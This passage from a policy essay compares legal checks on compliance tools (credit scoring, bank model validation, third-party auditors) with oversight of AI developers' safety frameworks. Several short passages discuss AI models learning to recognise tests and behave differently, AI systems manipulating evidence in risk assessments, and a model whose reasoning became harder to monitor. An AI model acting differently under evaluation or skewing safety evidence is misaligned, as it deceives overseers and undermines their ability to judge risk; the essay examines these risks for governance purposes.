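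As frameworks rely more on arguments, developers are also starting to use AI to judge those arguments. Anthropic's August report includes a section on Claude's review of the risk assessment. Because the report is partly about whether Claude models have hidden faults, a favourable review from Claude is weak evidence on that question. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage.

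### When the test comes before the law

In copyright or banking, critics of a compliance tool can compare its answer with what the law requires, but American law has no settled standard of acceptable risk for the risks in SB 53. Nobody can say that a threshold of 54% on a biology test distorts the law, because no court or legislature has said what the threshold should be.

The test may therefore supply the first legal standard. If a model contributed to a disaster and the victims sued, a court would probably ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. With few precedents, it might look at what other developers do, and their frameworks would be the obvious evidence. In Edelman's account, employers' grievance procedures gradually changed the meaning of an existing law, whereas here the industry's practice could shape the law's meaning from the beginning. The EU is a partial exception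 because the AI Act already requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, though its standards are still very general.

The analogy with the earlier cases is also imperfect because the model being tested can itself respond to the test. People edit videos to get past Content ID. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but engineers had written the software that did this. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, so checking that the developer is honest isn't enough.

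Explicit tests still have an advantage over unstated judgement because outsiders can check them. Critics could dispute OpenAI's treatment of refusals because the system card gave the scores and the method. Anyone can recalculate the 90% as 63% or 86% and argue about which is right. If OpenAI had announced only that its experts considered the model High, critics would have had much less evidence to examine.

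Precise commitments also make it possible to catch a company breaking them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The extension may have been sensible, but readers could judge it because the old policy had set a specific interval.

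Anthropic's current policy still contains checkable numbers, but many of them concern procedure. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment itself is adequate.

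## Which institutional checks keep a tool answerable to the law

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In older fields, a judge, an appeals body, a legislature or someone else outside the organisation can usually overrule a tool or force a change in it. Several of these checks have long but mixed records.

### Courts that look behind the score

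SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

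SCHUFA's last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. The right has exceptions for consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that national law authorises. If the lender alone had made a decision, nobody could have been made to explain the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have had to explain it, while the lender would have had to explain it but didn't have the information. The German court that referred the case warned of this gap.

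The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract, the National Law Review reports. A bank employee may look at the score before the bank replies, but the court noted that the score settles the outcome "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

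The SCHUFA test is useful because it depends on how people use a score in practice. New York's hiring-audit law depends largely on the formal weight an employer gives the software's output, whereas a judge applying the SCHUFA test would ask how often the software determines who gets rejected.

Someone has to prove how lenders use a credit score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that the Court of Justice did not presume that SCHUFA's scores generally decide loans, and left national courts to examine each case. That examination is difficult when a lender keeps no record of how often it departs from the score.

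German courts have since reached different conclusions. The Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a Bremen court awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance. But at a June 2026 hearing, judges of Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the preliminary view that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making (Ad Hoc News, 2026).

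A court can check a compliance tool against the law only if the law sets a requirement separate from the tool. In *Lenz*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether Universal had considered fair use, and in Poland's case the Court of Justice asked whether upload filters could tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Judges can ask a similar question under the AI Act, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 gives them little to apply beyond the developer's own safety framework.

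### Appeals and human review

The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the Court of Justice to rule. Appeals bodies can work faster and more cheaply. Under the Digital Services Act, a user who disagrees with a platform's decision can take it, for little or no fee, to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified.

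In the first half of 2025, these dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed, according to the European Commission. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform, but that figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed post.

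Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people with strong cases are more likely to persist. The rates do show that a platform's own review leaves many mistakes uncorrected. But few cases get this far. Users made 165 million internal appeals to platforms in two years, or about 41 million every six months. That is some 23,000 for each dispute the Commission counted, although the appeals figure covers more platforms. The dispute bodies' decisions are also not binding, so a platform can decline to restore the post.

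Many laws rely on a person to review the tool's output before it takes effect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They accept bad advice from an algorithm, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

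An earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen shows the problem. Participants predicted how risky criminal defendants were, using an algorithm's predictions as a guide. They did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate its predictions or their own were. An experienced judge might do better than these participants, who were online workers, but judges also have full caseloads and rarely find out which predictions were wrong.

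Green's more serious objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad tool look acceptable. An agency may adopt software it could not otherwise defend, then blame the reviewer when the software goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence.

Institutions can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting cases with known answers. In the earlier example of sanctions screening, an analyst who cleared every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time, so accuracy is a very poor measure of the analyst's attention. If the bank added 20 invented true matches to the queue and the analyst cleared 15 of them, the bank would know that the review was failing.

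Appeals also depend on people knowing that a decision has gone against them, which is a serious limit for AI safety. An uploader can see that a video has been removed, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm don't know that a developer's tests have wrongly cleared it. The nearest equivalent to an appeal on their behalf is an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. California also protects some employees of AI developers who report dangers.

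### Striking credit ratings out of the law

If a proxy has become part of the law, lawmakers can remove it. The United States did this with credit ratings after relying on them for more than 70 years.

In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. The aim was for banks to hold safe investments, and a letter grade was easy to check. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using the grades of "nationally recognized" agencies to set how much capital brokers needed. Other regulators copied the approach. By the 2000s ratings helped determine which bonds banks and money market funds could buy, and how much capital banks had to hold against them.

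The companies issuing the bonds paid for the ratings. Because the law gave legal effect to high ratings, these companies were also buying access to investors who could not otherwise purchase their bonds. The law professor Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory license" and argued that agencies could sell it even if their opinions were worth little. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

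Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told every federal agency to find the references to credit ratings in its regulations, remove them, and substitute a standard of creditworthiness of its own. The agencies chose several kinds of replacement:

- For bonds that a bank buys, the Comptroller adopted a legal standard. The issuer must have adequate capacity to meet its commitments, which means that the risk of default is low and the bank can expect full and timely payment. The bank may read the ratings but has to do its own analysis.
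- For the capital that banks hold against bundles of loans, regulators wrote a formula. Its inputs include how many of the loans are in arrears and how much loss other investors will absorb first.
- For foreign government debt, they turned to risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.
- For money market funds, the SEC made the fund's board responsible for finding that an investment carries minimal credit risk.

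Congress removed one proxy, credit ratings, and the agencies replaced it partly with judgement and partly with other proxies. The work was slow, and the SEC did not finish removing ratings from its money market fund rules until 2015. Ratings remain common in private contracts and investment policies, which section 939A doesn't cover.

Replacing a proxy can also weaken the rule it served. In a separate reform that began in 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and paid the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses instead. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found no sign that insurers could exploit flaws in the new estimates, but the capital insurers had to hold fell sharply.

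AI laws contain few proxies that lawmakers could strike out this way. The clearest are compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds by itself, but only the legislature can change California's. The capability tests in developers' safety frameworks are not in any statute, so if courts came to treat those tests as the measure of reasonable care, a legislature would have to pass a law saying they are not.

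### Validation inside the bank

American bank regulators also expect banks to check their own models. Guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller issued in 2011 asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the model, and have enough authority to get it changed. The guidance breaks validation into three kinds of work. Applied to a sanctions-screening tool, they might look like this:

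1. The validator examines whether the design makes sense, for example whether the matching formula can cope with names transliterated from Arabic.
2. Staff monitor the tool in use, which includes checking that it loads the full sanctions list every day.
3. The bank compares the tool's results with known outcomes, for instance by entering names that ought to match.

The second or third step would probably have exposed Starling's incomplete list years earlier.

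In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance and told banks to match their effort to each model's importance. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because they are changing so quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of those systems but have less official advice on how to validate them.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of about $6 billion in 2012 show how validation can fail even when a bank has an independent review group. In January of that year, while the trading unit responsible for the losses was exceeding its risk limits, the group approved a new model that cut the unit's measured risk by about half. The bank later found that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result.

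The reviewers had the right job title, but the traders badly wanted the model approved, and the investigation suggested that this pressure may have affected the review. The review failed on what the guidance calls influence, the hardest quality for an outsider to verify.

AI developers do something similar when they invite criticism of their risk assessments, but they can't fully check those assessments against outcomes. A bank can compare a year of predicted losses with the actual losses, but a developer that predicts a very low chance of a biological attack learns almost nothing from a year without one, because a careless developer would probably have seen no attack either.

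### Holding the toolmaker responsible

Under validation, each user examines a tool separately, even if thousands have bought the same one. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, Morse (2019) explores an alternative in which the government enforces the law directly against the software's maker.

Morse's main example is timekeeping software. Suppose that a program deducts two 15-minute breaks a day from each worker's hours, and that the workers in fact work through them. At $10 an hour and 200 days a year, each worker loses

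0.5 × $10 × 200 = $1,000.

If this happens to 10 million people, they lose $10 billion a year. Today a worker or an agency sues one employer at a time and recovers a small fraction of that. Under Morse's scheme, the government would prove the error once and multiply the damages to cover every user. The software's maker would be liable even if it had been careful, and would control the defence. It would pass the cost on through its licence fees, so software that overstated employers' rights would cost more than software that followed the law.

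The great advantage of making a vendor answer for its customers' violations is that one case corrects the tool for everyone who uses it. The FTC's order against accessiBe did not make the company answer for its customers' inaccessible websites.

Morse offers the scheme only as a thought experiment because it has several dangers. The software industry might gain too much influence over regulators, or regulators might push toolmakers to adopt the government's view of every doubtful question. Users could lose the chance to argue for a new reading of the law. Morse gives the example of Edith Windsor, who claimed a spouse's exemption from estate tax after her wife's death and won a Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage in 2013. If a tax program and the tax authority had already agreed that no exemption applied, her case might never have reached a court. Morse therefore insists that outsiders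 be able to challenge a tool's reading of the law even if the government has endorsed it. The scheme would also miss people who avoid compliance software, who may be richer or more inclined to break the law.

Where the law calls for judgement, strict liability also gives makers a reason to protect themselves by making their tools too strict, because they can't know in advance what a court will find "reasonable". Many of the programs in Escher and colleagues' experiment already overstated what the law requires. Central liability could make that tendency worse unless regulators also penalised false positives.

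Regulators who examine software on this scale also need tools that help answer legal questions. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners, who work in or alongside EU regulators, about deceptive design, or interfaces that mislead or pressure people into choices that benefit the company. Academics have built many programs to detect it automatically. The practitioners wanted evidence that a company had broken a particular legal provision, but many of the programs sort screens into categories that researchers invented.

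A pre-ticked consent box is an easy case, because the Court of Justice has ruled that such boxes do not give valid consent. An investigator who finds one has most of what is needed to show a violation. An "only two left" message is harder to judge. Software can find the words, but whether they mislead anyone depends on how many items the shop has in stock.

The practitioners also needed a transparent record of how a tool had gathered its evidence. Regulators can pursue only a few of the companies they might investigate, so a program that finds 10,000 suspicious screens may just add to their backlog. The interviews covered only nine people and took place in early 2025, before much more capable models became available. But even with better detection, regulators would still need to connect a finding to a law. The EU's AI Office will need to do the same when it runs its own evaluations, because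 a worrying score doesn't establish which duty a provider has breached.

### When the text overrules the code

All these checks assume that the law's text prevails if a tool conflicts with it. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Computing Research Association, makes this an explicit principle. It strongly favors automation and argues that computing could remove a lot of regulatory delay, but it treats the natural-language text as the authoritative source of legal meaning and any coded version as a supporting document.

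On this view, lawmakers should reserve executable rules for requirements that are precise and measurable. A Californian system that automates permits for home solar panels is a good fit. For other requirements, software can still help people find the duties, exceptions and cross-references in a long regulation without interpreting them.

Even precise legal text can need a judge to interpret it. A federal law on casinos run by Native American tribes listed tax provisions that would apply to the tribes and described them as covering reporting and withholding, but one of the chapters it cited imposes taxes on gambling. A program that followed the citation literally would have given the tribes the same exemption from those taxes that states have. In *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court treated the citation as a drafting mistake and held that the tribes had to pay. Two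 justices disagreed, so a programmer could not have found the answer by reading the text more carefully.

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that somebody has to be responsible for explaining each legal interpretation. He imagines a red-light camera that issues fines nobody can appeal and takes the money straight from the driver's bank account. He argues that this system only moves responsibility from officials and judges to programmers the driver will never meet, even though its supporters might say that it treats every driver alike. Pasquale would have software assist lawyers and officials, who would still give the reasons.

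Almost nobody disputes that the legal text should prevail, so endorsing the principle is easy. YouTube accepts that only a court can settle whether a use is fair, but its filter still decides nearly every case. The principle has some effect when a law gives people a way to invoke it. The US rule on government websites, for example, lets a government prove that a failed technical check harms nobody. The AI Act also puts its own text above the Code of Practice and benchmark scores. In California, however, the company's own text would largely be the authority in a dispute about acceptable risk.

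### Outside evaluators for AI

Courts and regulators can't correct an AI developer's tests without knowing what the tests involved, and much of the evidence is on the company's computers. Many people therefore want independent evaluators to examine that evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should.

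Outside evaluators currently get access usually because a company allows it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, and a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic made both decisions itself, possibly for good reasons.

California legislators have repeatedly tried to require outside audits of AI. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The final law omits this requirement, and legislators dropped similar ones from bills on companion chatbots and medical AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis for a July hearing, that no California audit requirement for AI had yet become law.

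In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that the state could not rely on AI auditors, because the profession barely existed and had neither common procedures nor rules of professional conduct. They wanted certified professionals who would face consequences for negligence. That demand is reasonable, since one auditor of hiring software in New York used scores from a random number generator. But when legislators proposed a register of auditors, the Chamber called it premature and warned that without clear standards it "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. If the state needs a profession before it can require audits, and standards before it can organise the profession, somebody has to set the standards first.

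StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to establish institutional checks. Under AB 1405, a state agency must open a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. The public will be able to report misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while the auditor takes part in the audit.

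The other law, SB 813, requires the same agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating expert evaluators, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. An early version of the bill would have given developers some protection from liability if their models were certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead makes an audit under the state's criteria "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. Under this provision, which may be the law's most important, a court can give a careful audit some weight and still find that the developer was careless.

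Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July, that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The attorney general can see the report, and the public gets a summary.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would license the evaluators. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set their qualifications, review their findings, refer cases to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke licences. Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. Under that proposal, evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish their disagreements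 with the company's conclusions.

| | Must a developer have an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | The developer chooses one that meets the law's conditions | The developer |
| California's two laws | No | A state agency | The developer may, at market rates |
| Draft federal bill | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre grants licences | The developer |
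| Anthropic's June proposal | Yes, regularly | Perhaps a licensing system | Perhaps the government or a shared fund |

The regimes also differ in what an evaluator may criticise. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework could give a perfect report even if the framework is weak. The federal draft would have evaluators assess whether the framework is adequate, and Anthropic's proposal would have them judge the level of risk. Both assessments would be much more informative than a compliance check, but they depend more on the evaluator's independence.

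### Who pays the evaluator

Under SB 813, a designated evaluator may not accept a fee that depends on the result, but it still has a large incentive to please clients so that they return. If a hypothetical client pays $2 million a year and might stay for ten years, a harsh verdict could cost the evaluator close to $20 million in future business, even though this year's fee is safe.

The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated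 some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the central fund. The repeated measurements may have been just as important, and they are harder to copy for AI. A second technician can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two competent evaluators about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

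Credit ratings show the risk of relying on licensing. The SEC officially recognised the rating agencies, regulators gave their ratings legal effect, and issuers paid for them. Recognition made the ratings more valuable but did not make them reliable. Under the federal draft, the government would license evaluators and developers would hire their own. If a later law also protected any developer with a favourable report from liability, evaluators would be selling something very like a rating agency's regulatory licence. California avoids granting that protection by making audits relevant but not conclusive.

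Anthropic's suggestion of government or pooled funding would address the conflict more directly, although Anthropic also has an interest in the rules for its own evaluators. A pooled fund would also need someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators.

### A public list of judgement calls

An independent evaluator can still miss a value judgement that looks like a routine choice of method. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make value judgements. The list could follow the stages that the Code of Practice already uses, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle, but the AI Office would not prescribe the decision.

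One entry would be how to score a refusal, and another would be whether to release a model that has become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable. The company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of reliability. Better science could improve the monitoring, but it can't determine how much loss is tolerable.

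The experiment with 52 speeding programs suggests why such a list could help. The students who wrote the programs had to decide what counts as a single offence. A legislature that had known this would come up could have settled it in a sentence, but the students had no reason to report the choice because they saw it as part of writing the program.

The AI Office could also compare companies. If one developer counts refusals as successes and another leaves them out, they could report 90% and 86% for identical answers. With both choices on record, an official could recalculate the scores the same way and see which company regularly picks the more lenient method.

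Nobody has tried the proposal, and it has obvious weaknesses. Developers could answer with boilerplate, as companies often do in compulsory disclosures. A choice that the regulator had not thought to list would stay hidden, and its absence from the list might make it seem less risky. Disclosure also wouldn't oblige a developer to change anything. If the AI Office thought a choice left too much risk, it would still have to show that the choice breached the Act.
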